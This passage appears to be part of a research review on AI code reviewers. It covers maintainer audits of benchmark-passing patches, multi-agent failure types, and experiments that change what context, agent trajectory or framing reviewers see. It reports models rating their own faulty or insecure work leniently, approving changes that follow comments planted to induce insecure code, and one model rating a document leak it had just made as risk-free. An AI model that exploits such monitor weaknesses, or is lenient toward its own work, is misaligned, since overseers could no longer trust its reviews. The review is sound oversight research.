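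In METR's next, much larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. They also reviewed 47 changes that human programmers had written for the same tasks and that the projects had merged years earlier. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR expressed each model's result as a percentage of that baseline. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests.

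The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. The options included failing to solve the problem, breaking other code, and poor code quality, which covered wordy code and departures from the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 passed far more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected most of the additional passing changes for quality alone. GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Anthropic models. METR had asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

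METR does not say how many of the quality rejections involved a rule the agent could not have known. The runs came from Epoch AI, whose published prompt covers the problem report, the project's code, the available tools and budget, and a ban on editing tests, but not the project's standards. The prompt for these older runs may have differed. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the quality problems. If so, those problems came more from missing instructions than from the agent's mistakes. An AI reviewer given only the report and the diff would not know the standards either, and would probably approve such changes.

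The agent's understanding of the task probably doesn't explain every rejection, since maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. Standards may have changed, or maintainers may disagree with each other. The reviews were also artificial: the decisions were hypothetical, the usual automatic checks were unavailable, and the agents could not respond to comments as a human author would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may follow project conventions better.

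Maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. OpenAI's audit had found tests that reject valid solutions in a large share of its 138 problems. Both results can be right despite the apparent conflict. A change that fails a flawed test may still be bad, and a maintainer may refuse a working change because of its quality. OpenAI also picked problems that o3 kept failing, while METR's 31 changes came from a pilot and a later check. Finally, one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

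### Failures among cooperating agents

The audits so far involve one agent and an outside check, but Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several AI agents share a task and some check the others' work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, they sort failures into 14 types. They developed these types from 150 records of runs, then applied them to 1,642 records from seven systems. Agreement between human annotators was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI model did most of the labelling, and its agreement with the human experts was 0.77.

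Of the labelled failures, 44.2% belonged to system design, 32.3% to misalignment between agents, and 23.5% to verification. The system design category includes agents that repeated steps (15.7%) and agents that did not know when to stop, so 44.2% is not the share of misunderstood tasks. Failure to follow the task specification, which can include slips, accounts for 11.8%. The misalignment category is similarly broad and includes agents that ignored each other's messages or acted against their own reasoning.

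The verification failures are the most relevant to AI review. In one case, a checking agent approved a chess program after superficial checks, without testing it against the rules of chess. The agent may have thought the program only had to run, or it may have known that the program had to follow the rules but failed to check. When Cemri and colleagues had a system check its work against the overall objective, more of its programs succeeded. Correcting the checker's criteria could explain the improvement, but so could the extra checking.

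More recent studies have applied the same 14 types to newer systems. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) found coordination failures in 67.8% of conversations between small open models and verification failures in 58.8%. These are shares of conversations, and one conversation can have several failures, so they do not show a rise from the 2025 figures. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), where an agent could consult a stronger model, the main errors in failed runs were ignoring the other model's input and verifying incorrectly. On software tasks, agents ignored advice especially often when they did not control when they received it. Many AI reviewers also comment unasked.

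*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 types of failure, and poor information sharing was among the rarest. Agents may seldom withhold what others need, or annotators may miss some cases because they work from the record of a run. They can easily see an ignored message there, but they have much less to go on when two agents assume different meanings of "loan history" and never discuss it.

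## Experiments that change what the reviewer is shown

The audits show that requests often leave out what a check requires, but not whether an AI reviewer would do better with more information. Experiments can test this by having a reviewer judge the same changes with different material each time. Some experiments add more of the project's code, which mainly shows how the program works. Others add the agent's trajectory, which also shows what the user asked for and how the agent interpreted it. The trajectory is therefore more relevant to task-frame mismatch, although code can sometimes reveal what a change is for.

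### More of the project's code

In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) collected 350 pull requests that human reviewers had commented on, and used 100 of them to test eight AI models. Each model reviewed every pull request in three fixed versions. The first contained a short statement of the task, the pull request's title and shortened description, a language model's summary of the main changes, and the diff. The second added surrounding code, and the third also added outlines of the project's tests. The versions differed little in length, at about 2,000, 2,200 and 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The models could not open any other files.

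With the bare version, the models found 21–31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, according to the results table, though the abstract gives the range as 15–31%. Kumar expected the surrounding code to help with issues that depend on unchanged parts of the same file. But when the code was added on pull requests with such issues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 and DeepSeek V3's from 0.20 to 0.10.

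Kumar concludes that all eight models got steadily worse as the context grew, but the table only partly supports this. Every model scored lower with surrounding code than without it. When the test outlines were added as well, six models fell further, some only slightly (GPT-4o-mini went from 0.095 to 0.093), but Mistral Large 3 rose from 0.125 to 0.135 and Mistral Small from 0.080 to 0.091. Kumar's scoring formula gives recall, the share of issues found, a weight of 40%, and it also rewards precision and subtracts points for invented problems and repetition. Kumar reports recall separately only for the version without surrounding code, so the lower scores could come from more mistaken comments rather than fewer issues found.

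Kumar attributes the result to the extra code distracting the models from the changed lines. But the extra code may instead have displaced part of the diff. This code, taken from the changed files, had a budget of 400 to 800 tokens, yet adding it lengthened the whole prompt by only about 200. Kumar does not report how long the diff was in each version. The diff was incomplete in any case, because it covered at most four files while the median pull request in the collection changed six, so some of the human comments probably concerned code that the models never saw.

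The models are also old now. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer reviewers usually have tools for opening any file. For the question of task frames, though, the main limitation is that even the bare version included the purpose of the change, so the experiment tests whether seeing more code helps a reviewer that already has a description of the task.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much the same question in *AACR-Bench*, using 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. The reviewers always had each pull request's title and description. Some also received three pieces of code from elsewhere in the project, retrieved either with BM25, a long-established formula for matching words, or with embeddings, which match text by meaning. In another condition, the reviewer worked inside Claude Code and chose what to look up.

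The BM25 rows in the main results table appear to have the wrong model names. As printed, they show BM25 retrieval lowering Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 31%. With the names corrected, BM25 changes no model's F1 score by more than 0.7 points. Another table splits recall by how much context each issue requires, and averaging those figures over the 1,505 issues should give each model's overall recall. The averages match the main table exactly for the reviewers without retrieved code. For BM25, the calculation gives Claude a recall of 43.6%, which the main table lists under GPT-5.2, and the other four models are out of place too.

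Retrieved code made little difference even for the 233 issues that the annotators said required knowledge of the wider project. Claude found 38.6% of these without retrieved code, 38.6% with BM25 and 40.8% with embeddings. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with either kind of retrieval than with none. Three pieces of code may have been too few to include the relevant one. A lack of code can cause errors. *Agentic Code Reasoning*, a 2026 study of AI models that check code changes, describes a verifier that guessed what outside libraries did from the names of their functions because it could not read their source.

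Letting the reviewer look things up changed the results far more. In Claude Code, Claude's precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, while its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. It wrote roughly one-nineteenth as many comments as it had without tools. The change seems to come largely from a stricter threshold for commenting, although the tools may also have helped Claude dismiss wrong suspicions. The other four models lost even more of their recall and gained much less precision. Recall is probably overstated throughout the study, because 1,114 of the reference comments came from AI models, including all five under test. Engineers verified those comments, but a model could still get credit for repeating something it had found before.

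Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, gave their reviewer much less information to start with. DeepSeek-V3 reviewed 1,438 small changes to Go programs, and in the barest condition it saw only the changed lines, with no description of the task. For the main measure, another model edited the code in response to each comment, and the researchers counted a success if any of the edits exactly matched the revision the human programmer eventually made. Even the original human comments succeed only 36.1% of the time on this measure.

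| Code added to the changed lines | Average comments | Success with a detailed prompt | Success with a simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Random code from files in the same commit | 3.9 | 23.0% | Not tested |
| The surrounding function | 3.7 | 23.6% | 23.9% |
| Definitions and uses of the names in the change | 3.7 | 23.7% | 22.3% |
| Similar code from files in the same commit | 3.9 | 24.0% | 22.1% |
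| The surrounding function and similar code | 4.1 | 25.6% | 24.4% |
| All three selected kinds | 4.3 | 24.9% | 24.7% |

With the detailed prompt, which listed common defect types, each of the three kinds of code helped a little, but the best pair did better than all three together. With the simple prompt, all three together did best, and two of them didn't help on their own. Part of the improvement may come from longer lists of comments, since each extra comment is another chance to match the human revision. Even random code led to more comments and more successes.

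Code can reveal a requirement that nobody has told the reviewer. In one example, a change to a Google project added a function that used the "v1alpha1" version of an interface, and the human reviewer asked whether it should be "v1beta1". When DeepSeek-V3 saw only the changed lines, it suggested checking that an item existed before deleting it. It raised the version problem once it saw similar code in another file from the same commit, which used v1beta1. That file made the programmer's intended version fairly clear.

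Showing the reviewer more code can also make it miss such a clue. In a change to the monitoring program Kiali, a line that dealt with encrypted connections was wrongly labelled "http" instead of "tls". The reviewer noticed the error when it saw the surrounding function and similar code, which paired "http" with a different function. When Sun and colleagues also added definitions and uses, the reviewer no longer mentioned the label, although it was still shown the clue.

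### The agent's own record

A trajectory contains information that project code can't supply, such as the librarian's answers in the library example. It may also contain signs of the agent's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a 2026 study of long agent runs, reports that 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

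*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of whether a reviewer can use this record. Three agents, running on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each attempted the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, Datacurve's coding benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed all 339 implementations in each of two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, making six combinations of author and reviewer. In every condition, the reviewer could inspect the final code and the rest of the project.

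Measuring recall requires a list of known problems, and none existed for this code. The researchers made one by giving GPT-5.6 Sol the task description, the agent's code and the benchmark's hidden solution, and asking it to write review comments about the agent's code, which produced 882 reference comments. They had tested the procedure on 100 pull requests by human programmers, using the code from before and after review. A model reconstructed about 81% of the 126 human comments from the differences, and everything it wrote matched something a human had said.

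That test was easier than the real use. The programmers had presumably changed their code because of the comments, so the later version contained the answers. A DeepSWE solution is a separate program, not a correction of the agent's work, so a difference between them may only reflect another valid design. OpenAI found the same weakness in many SWE-bench tests. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the reference comments, did the reviews and decided which comments matched, which could raise every recall figure in the study but is less likely to explain the differences between conditions.

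Reviewers that worked from the diff and the project alone found 23.03% of the reference comments on average. With access to the full trajectory, they found 25.87%. Recall rose in four of the six combinations. It fell in the two where GPT-5.6 Sol had written the code, but only by two comments out of 185 in one harness and one in the other. The reviewers retrieved only about 10% of the trajectory's text.

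A more serious problem for anyone interested in task frames is that the diff-only reviewer received no description of the task. It had to infer from the code what the user wanted, while every reviewer with trajectory material could also obtain the user's original request. The improvement therefore combines the value of knowing the request with the value of knowing what the agent did. No condition in the study gave the reviewer only the diff and the request. A team whose reviewer already sees the request should expect a smaller gain, and possibly none.

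Giving a reviewer the original request does not by itself make it reliable. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models the original problem report and the project's code but withheld the author agent's messages. The models reviewed 90 changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, 55 of which were wrong. Even at the best setting, the reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong changes. For 32 of the 55, however, the report may not require the behaviour that the change got wrong, in which case even a careful reviewer would have had no clear reason to object.

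### How the record led to a defect

Luo and colleagues illustrate the use of a trajectory with a task from cattrs, a Python library that turns loosely structured data into typed objects. For instance, it can turn the text "1" into an object called `Inner` whose field `x` holds the number 1. Developers can override this conversion by registering a hook, their own function for building objects of a certain type.

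The user asked for a way to convert data partially, so that if some fields were invalid, the library would keep the valid ones and report the errors. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, decided to leave the existing conversion code unchanged and write a separate path. At its eighth step, it explained that the new path could still pass individual fields to registered hooks, so custom behaviour would be preserved.

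The reviewer read this explanation and tested it. It registered a hook for `Inner` that returned an object containing 999 whatever the input, then converted the text "1" with both the existing method and the new one. The existing method returned 999, which showed that it had called the hook. The new method returned 1, so it had bypassed the hook and converted the text itself.

A result of 1 looks like a correct conversion to anyone who does not know about the hook. In the set model from earlier, this defect is a slip because the agent knew that hooks had to keep working, but its code did not meet that requirement. The reviewer learned from the trajectory what the requirement was and where the code might have gone wrong. A reviewer with only the diff might also have thought to test hooks, so the example doesn't show that such a reviewer would have missed the defect. Finding the defect also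 depended on the reviewer doubting the agent's explanation, since it would have had less reason to run the test if it had taken the explanation as fact.

### Four ways to present a trajectory

Because the reviewers had read so little of the full record, Luo and colleagues also tried four other ways of using it. The simplest, called Messages, keeps everything the user and the agent wrote, in order, and drops the tool calls and their results. The reviewer gets the request, the agent's plans and explanations, and the agent's closing summary, and must check this account against the code.

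With self-selected signals, the reviewer receives the full record and must study it before looking at any code. It lists the requirements in the user's request, then picks out the messages, actions and results it considers useful. It decides how much of this material to keep and how to arrange it.

The evidence-linked map is more structured. A coordinating model extracts the requirements and writes a list of facts and questions, each citing the event in the trajectory that prompted it. The map distinguishes what the record directly shows from what the coordinator infers. Each priority question names a place in the code, a case where it might fail, and a test for that case. The map then stays fixed while the reviewer runs up to ten such tests. A separate pass starts from the code instead of the map, in case the map missed something.

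The last method, adversarial scrutiny, reverses the order. The reviewer inspects the code and forms an opinion before it opens the trajectory, then uses the agent's assumptions, safety claims and test results to challenge that opinion. It may report only concrete problems in the code, not bad planning or skipped steps.

| What the reviewer used | Recall | Recall on problems behind test failures | Comments written | Typical cost per review |
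|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 23.0% | 22.9% | 1,945 | $0.36–0.56 |
| Messages | 29.0% | 30.8% | 1,890 | $0.45–0.60 |
| Self-selected signals | 27.8% | 31.7% | 1,807 | $0.60–0.91 |
| Evidence-linked map | 30.4% | 40.4% | 1,994 | $1.13–2.06 |
| Adversarial scrutiny | 27.1% | 32.5% | 2,145 | $0.71–1.06 |

The recall figures are averages over the six combinations, the comments are totals, and the costs are the range of the six medians. All four methods did better than giving the reviewer unrestricted access to the full trajectory. When the researchers repeated one combination three times, Messages and the map both scored 36.7% and the diff alone scored 27.1%, so their advantage over the diff is unlikely to be due to chance.

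The study does not report precision, because a comment that matches nothing on the reference list may still be correct. But the number of comments gives some indication of whether the reviewers had merely become more willing to flag problems. With Messages, they wrote slightly fewer comments than with the diff alone but covered more of the reference list, with 545 matches instead of 428 (each reference comment counts twice, once for each harness). This suggests that they became better at telling real problems from false ones, as the set model predicts when a reviewer learns more of the user's requirements. Reviewers wrote more comments under adversarial scrutiny, which makes the results of that method harder to interpret.

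The map's results are also harder to interpret because its reviewers did more work. They processed roughly three to six times as much input as the diff-only reviewers, and their median review times were 3.2 to 7.1 minutes, compared with 1.9 to 2.4. Extra work can help without any new information. When Shen and colleagues raised the effort setting of Claude Opus 5.5 from low to high, the share of wrong changes it accepted fell from 67% to 45%. Diff-only reviewers that did as much work as the map's reviewers might have closed part of the gap. The messages condition took little more work than the diff-only condition, so its improvement is stronger evidence that the information mattered.

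The map's largest advantage was on problems that explained why the agent's code had failed the benchmark's tests, but only 51 of the reference comments were about such problems. One case shows how the map can turn a test result into a further question to check. An agent was adding a setting to FastAPI, a web services framework that lets groups of pages sit inside other groups. The setting could be on, off or unset. One of the agent's tests had failed because the wrong group's setting took priority, and the agent fixed that case. The map included the question of whether the fix also worked for groups nested more deeply. The reviewer tried it and got an error, because the code had turned "unset" into "off" at the inner level and then ignored the outer group's "on".

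Questions like this suggest that the map contributes something beyond the request. Luo and colleagues found that 98.7% of the 4,928 questions in the maps cited at least one event other than the request. But a question can cite a later event and still depend mainly on the request, and the researchers did not trace how many of the successful comments came from the request and how many from later events. Reading the agent's history may also have drawbacks. Reviewers using the map missed 140 of the 428 matches made with the diff alone. Some of these misses are ordinary variation between two runs of the same model, but the map may have drawn attention away from the other problems.

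### When the record misleads the reviewer

A reviewer has to accept correct work as well as catch defects, so higher recall alone does not settle whether it should see the trajectory. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a study by Guo and colleagues found the full trajectory did not give the best balance between catching incorrect changes and accepting correct ones. This is compatible with the higher recall from the full trajectory, because a reviewer can catch more defects and also reject more correct work. It also fits the better results from selected or rearranged records.

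Estes and colleagues mention other research in which reading trajectories made verifiers better at choosing among candidate changes, but the agent's reasoning could mislead them. As in the set model, a reviewer that accepts the agent's account of the task shares its omissions. The library agent's record would have explained that the agent copied the staff export's columns because staff already used them. A reviewer might find this sensible and not ask whether members should see the staff notes, though it might have asked without the explanation.

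Seeing the record could also make a reviewer reject good work. In *AgentLens*, 10.7% of the successful runs examined reached a correct change through a poor process, such as trying things blindly or not checking the result. A reviewer that judged the process could easily reject these changes, which is presumably why adversarial scrutiny allows only complaints about the code.

Researchers have tried showing the reviewer the useful parts of a trajectory without the agent's arguments. *Abstain and Validate*, a 2025 paper on automatic bug repair, describes a reviewer that receives the bug report, the diff and the results of the tests the agent ran. It also gets a specification of the correct fix, which a language model writes from the bug report and the original code. According to the paper, this specification can be wrong and can mislead the reviewer, which would then adopt a misunderstanding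 from the model that wrote the specification.

*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) does the opposite and hides the request at first. A model infers what problem the agent was solving from the code change and the trajectory, then compares it with the problem the user reported. If the agent's stated intention conflicts with the code, the method relies on the code. In the library example, the reconstructed problem might be "let members download everything staff can see about their loans". Comparing this with the librarian's request could reveal that the agent had added something. However, the comparison is still limited by what the librarian wrote, and she did not mention staff notes.

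Estes and colleagues propose a short summary based on what human reviewers ask about a change, with every item pointing to a step in the trajectory. The summary would label the agent's reasoning as its own explanation, not as fact. It would also show whether the agent wrote the tests it passed or they belonged to the project. The source of the tests matters because an agent that misunderstands a task is likely to write tests with the same misunderstanding. Estes and colleagues have not yet tested whether such summaries improve reviews.

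### Why the results seem to conflict

Extra context seems to harm or hardly affect reviews in some experiments and improve them in others. This may be partly because the reviewers knew different things before the context was added.

| Study | Did the reviewer with the least material have a description of the task? | What the experiment added | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Yes | Surrounding code and test outlines | Lower combined scores |
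| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Three retrieved pieces of code | Almost none |
| Sun and colleagues | No | Up to three kinds of code | More successes with most combinations |
| Luo and colleagues | No | The agent's record, including the request | Higher recall on average |

Extra material helped in the two studies where the reviewer started without a description of the task, but not in the two where it had one. This would make sense if the main thing missing for a reviewer that sees only code is an idea of what the code is for. The four studies cannot establish this because they differ in many other ways, and the small benefit from random code in the Go study suggests that something else also contributed.

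The scoring also differed. The Go reviewer succeeded if any comment on its list led to the right revision, so longer lists could only help. Under Kumar's formula, extra comments could lower the score if they were repetitive or wrong. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 104 research papers and criticised the field's reliance on measures that are uncalibrated or poorly matched to the purpose of review.

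The form of the material also matters. Kumar's models received everything in one block of text and could not follow up on any of it. GPT-5.6 Sol could open files, run code and choose which parts of a trajectory to read, but it still did better with a selection than with the whole record. In the Go study, the best combination of code depended on the wording of the prompt. Knowing only that a reviewer will get more context is therefore not enough to predict whether it will improve.

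Finally, the studies used different generations of models to write and review code, so a result about one agent's work may not hold for its successor. The trajectory experiment may be an example. The evidence-linked map improved recall by only about two or three percentage points on GPT-5.6 Sol's code, compared with 8 to 12 points on the other two agents' code. GPT-5.6 Sol may have left subtler problems. But it was also the reviewer, so it may have repeated the assumptions it made when writing the code, in which case the record of its own work would have added little to its review. The experiment used only one reviewer model, and a second would have helped to separate these explanations.

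## Experiments that change how the same work is presented to the reviewer

The agent's record tells a reviewer about the task, but it also changes how the work appears. For example, it can make the work look like the reviewer's own, or include the agent's assurance that everything has been checked. Some experiments isolate these influences by keeping the work and the task fixed and changing only the presentation. Any change in the verdict then can't come from new information about what the user wanted. Most of these effects are therefore not task-frame mismatches, but they matter here because the obvious remedy for a mismatch, showing the reviewer more of the agent's view, can cause them.

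### Whose work it appears to be

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models rate work more leniently when it seems to be their own. The models rated work in three formats. In the baseline, the work appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the work and the rating in a single reply.

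The main tests covered ten models and four datasets. In one dataset, the models rated whether fixes for real software problems were correct. Another used similar problems, with comments the researchers had added to the code that led the models to write something insecure. The models then rated the risk or decided whether to approve the change. The remaining two datasets involved tool use. One contained 200 written scenarios, such as phishing emails, and the other was a simulated office in which a model could leak confidential documents.

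On the correctness task, Khullar and colleagues measured how well GPT-5's ratings separated its own working fixes from its faulty ones. They used the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Ratings rose more for faulty fixes than for working ones, so GPT-5 became worse at telling them apart as well as more lenient. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, the score was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. A company that tested its reviewer only on other models' work could easily miss the problem.

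In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure change when the conversation presented it as the model's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

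Merely naming the author had little effect. In new conversations, the researchers told each model that it had written the insecure code, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the work was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written it.

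Khullar and colleagues infer from this that models recognise their own work in some way. If so, they probably can't identify it when asked. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models asked to recognise their own code scored between 49% and 58% in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, which is close to guessing. A fresh session with the same model is therefore unlikely to identify the author and be lenient for that reason, but it may still share the author's blind spots.

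The size of the bias in ordinary use is unknown. The conversations were short, the software problems were ones a weaker model had failed to solve, and the security test kept only cases where a model had followed the planted comment.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran a related test in which the models had to correct an error instead of rating it. Tsui inserted the same mistake, such as "the answer is 3" to the question of what 1 + 1 is, either into the user's message or into the model's own reply, and let the model continue. The blind spot is the share of its correcting ability that the model loses when the mistake is in its own reply:

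blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that reached the right answer 28% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could usually correct the error but did not do so unprompted. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (2026) found a similar pattern in tool use, where 12 models reliably identified errors that came from the user but struggled with those from the assistant.

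The 64.5% probably overstates the problem for current agents, since reasoning models had a small blind spot and sometimes a negative one, meaning they recovered from more of their own errors than the user's. On school mathematics, one such model recovered from 91.6% of errors in its own replies and 88.9% of the same errors in the user's message. This conflicts somewhat with the finding that self-attribution bias persists in reasoning models, but continuing towards a right answer is a different task from rating finished work.

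The 64.5% figure also comes from inserted mistakes. When Tsui moved models' naturally occurring mistakes into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest. This result is much less encouraging than GPT-5's near-perfect separation of its own fixes in a new conversation, though the gap may reflect the models, the tasks or the difference between rating and correcting. Moving work to a new conversation removes only the errors that come from the original conversation. A reviewer that lacks the relevant knowledge or misreads the request will still have that problem in the new one.

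### Whether the reviewer sits in the same conversation

The simplest way to remove the conversation is to start a new one. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. The same model reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

| Review | What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 | p-value against the fresh session |
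|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | – |
| Single self-review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| Fresh session with the request | The original prompt and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Second self-review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equally good, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. By that standard, the fresh session beat the second self-review, but the data do not establish that it beats one self-review or a reviewer that also has the original prompt. If a team wants a second look, a fresh session seems the better choice.

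These figures come from the second version of the paper. The first version reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but its tests used only the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%. The fresh session scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two runs and did not rank first in either.

Song also excluded one of the three runs of the single self-review. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output. The run had an F1 score of 19.4%, against 25.7% and 28.6% for the other two. With it included, all three comparisons would be statistically significant. The exclusion seems right, but the main conclusion then depends on a single run, and Song describes the records of the other self-reviews as unverified.

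The conditions also differed in language. The work and the list of planted errors were in Korean. Reviewers in the original conversation wrote in Korean, while those in fresh sessions wrote in English. English may have helped the fresh-session reviewers reason, but it may also have lowered their scores, because the scoring program compared keywords in their reviews with the Korean list. This language difference complicates even the clearest result, the advantage over a second self-review.

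The scoring had other weaknesses. A comment counted as a match if it earned enough points for being near the planted error, sharing keywords with its description and naming the right type of error. A correct comment could fail because it was worded differently from the description, and a comment about a real error that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how good the reviews were in absolute terms.

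For task frames, the most interesting comparison is between the two fresh sessions. The reviewer that had the original prompt scored 4.8 points lower. This is weak evidence that reviewers do better without knowing what the user asked for, because the statistics are uncertain and the experiment gave the reviewer little opportunity to use the request. One planted error made a calendar program count Saturdays as business days, and another credited the wrong company with inventing a protocol. A reviewer could catch either error without knowing what a particular user wanted. The instructions covered accuracy, consistency, fitness for use, possible misreadings and completeness, but not whether the work did what the user had requested.

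*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up on the same 30 pieces, used reviewers from other companies. Withholding the request raised F1 by 2.2 and 3.0 points for two Gemini models and lowered it by 0.2 points for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, and they depend on how crashed reviews are counted. The choice of reviewers mattered more than whether they saw the request. One review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different ones.

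Khullar and colleagues found that reviewing in the same conversation clearly made reviews worse, but Song did not. One possible reason is that Song planted the errors. Self-attribution bias was weak for work the model had not really produced, and a model may treat a planted error more like someone else's mistake.

### How the job is described

A reviewer also gets a description of its job, often with details about the author and earlier checks. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) varied this text while eight models judged whether the same pieces of code were safe or vulnerable. They tested a reassuring and an alarming version of each influence, in two wordings.

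| What varied | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Average susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of the task | Recognising safe code prevents delays, or: verify that the code follows security guidelines | Missing a flaw can cause a breach, or: identify violations of the guidelines | 33.2% |
| Anchoring on an earlier result | An automated analysis marked the code safe, or it passed the checks | The analysis marked it vulnerable, or it did not pass | 23.5% |
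| The author's reputation | A principal security engineer, or a long-standing contributor | A new junior developer, or a first-time contributor with a rejected earlier change | 18.4% |

To compute susceptibility, the researchers took the absolute difference in recall between the alarming and reassuring versions and divided it by recall under a neutral prompt. Suppose a model finds 60% of the flaws with the neutral prompt, 65% with the alarming version and 45% with the reassuring one. The gap is 20 points, so its susceptibility is 20/60, or 33%. The averages in the table cover all eight models, three programming languages and both wordings. Because susceptibility measures the gap between two extremes, a figure of 33.2% does not mean that a bad prompt makes a model miss a third of the flaws. The same gap also gives a higher susceptibility for a model that finds fewer flaws with the neutral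 prompt.

The sentence about preventing delays lowered recall on C and C++ code by an average of 25 points compared with the neutral prompt, while the warning about a breach left it almost unchanged. Perhaps a reviewer looking for security flaws already assumes a breach would be dangerous, while the need to avoid delays gives it a new reason to approve. In the other pair of prompts, the more alarming wording had most of the effect. Asking a model to look for violations raised recall by 16 points, while asking it to verify compliance lowered recall by less than 4.

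These changes did not make the reviewers better or worse at telling flawed code from safe code. The C and C++ test had 435 vulnerable functions and 435 harmless counterparts. With equal numbers, precision depends only on recall and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless functions that the reviewer flags:

precision = recall / (recall + false-alarm rate)

If a prompt raises recall from 60% to 80% and the false-alarm rate from 55% to 75%, precision stays at 52%. The reviewer finds more flaws only because it flags more of everything. In the experiment, precision stayed between 49% and 55% across all prompts, and the false-alarm rate rose 0.99 points for each point of recall gained. In signal detection terms, the wording changed the reviewer's readiness to flag but not its ability to discriminate.

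The models' explanations support this reading. GPT-5.2 judged nine vulnerable functions safe under the neutral prompt and when told that a junior developer had written them, but it flagged all nine when told that the author was a security expert. It identified the actual flaw in only two, was partly right about two more, and gave a plainly wrong reason for the other five.

The flat precision doesn't show whether the same wording would impair a skilled reviewer. Flagging functions at random would also give a precision of 50%, so these reviewers could barely tell flawed code from safe code under any prompt and had little skill to lose. GPT-5's ratings of its own fixes show that presentation can reduce a reviewer's discrimination when it is strong to begin with.

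Naming the author hardly mattered when the labels said only which model had written the code, but reputation influenced reviewers when the labels suggested how good the author was. Open models were also about six times as susceptible to reputation as commercial ones. A small average effect can still hide changes in both directions. When the author was presented as an expert instead of a junior developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 12 vulnerabilities that it otherwise found, but found 15 that it otherwise missed.

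### False reassurance and false warnings

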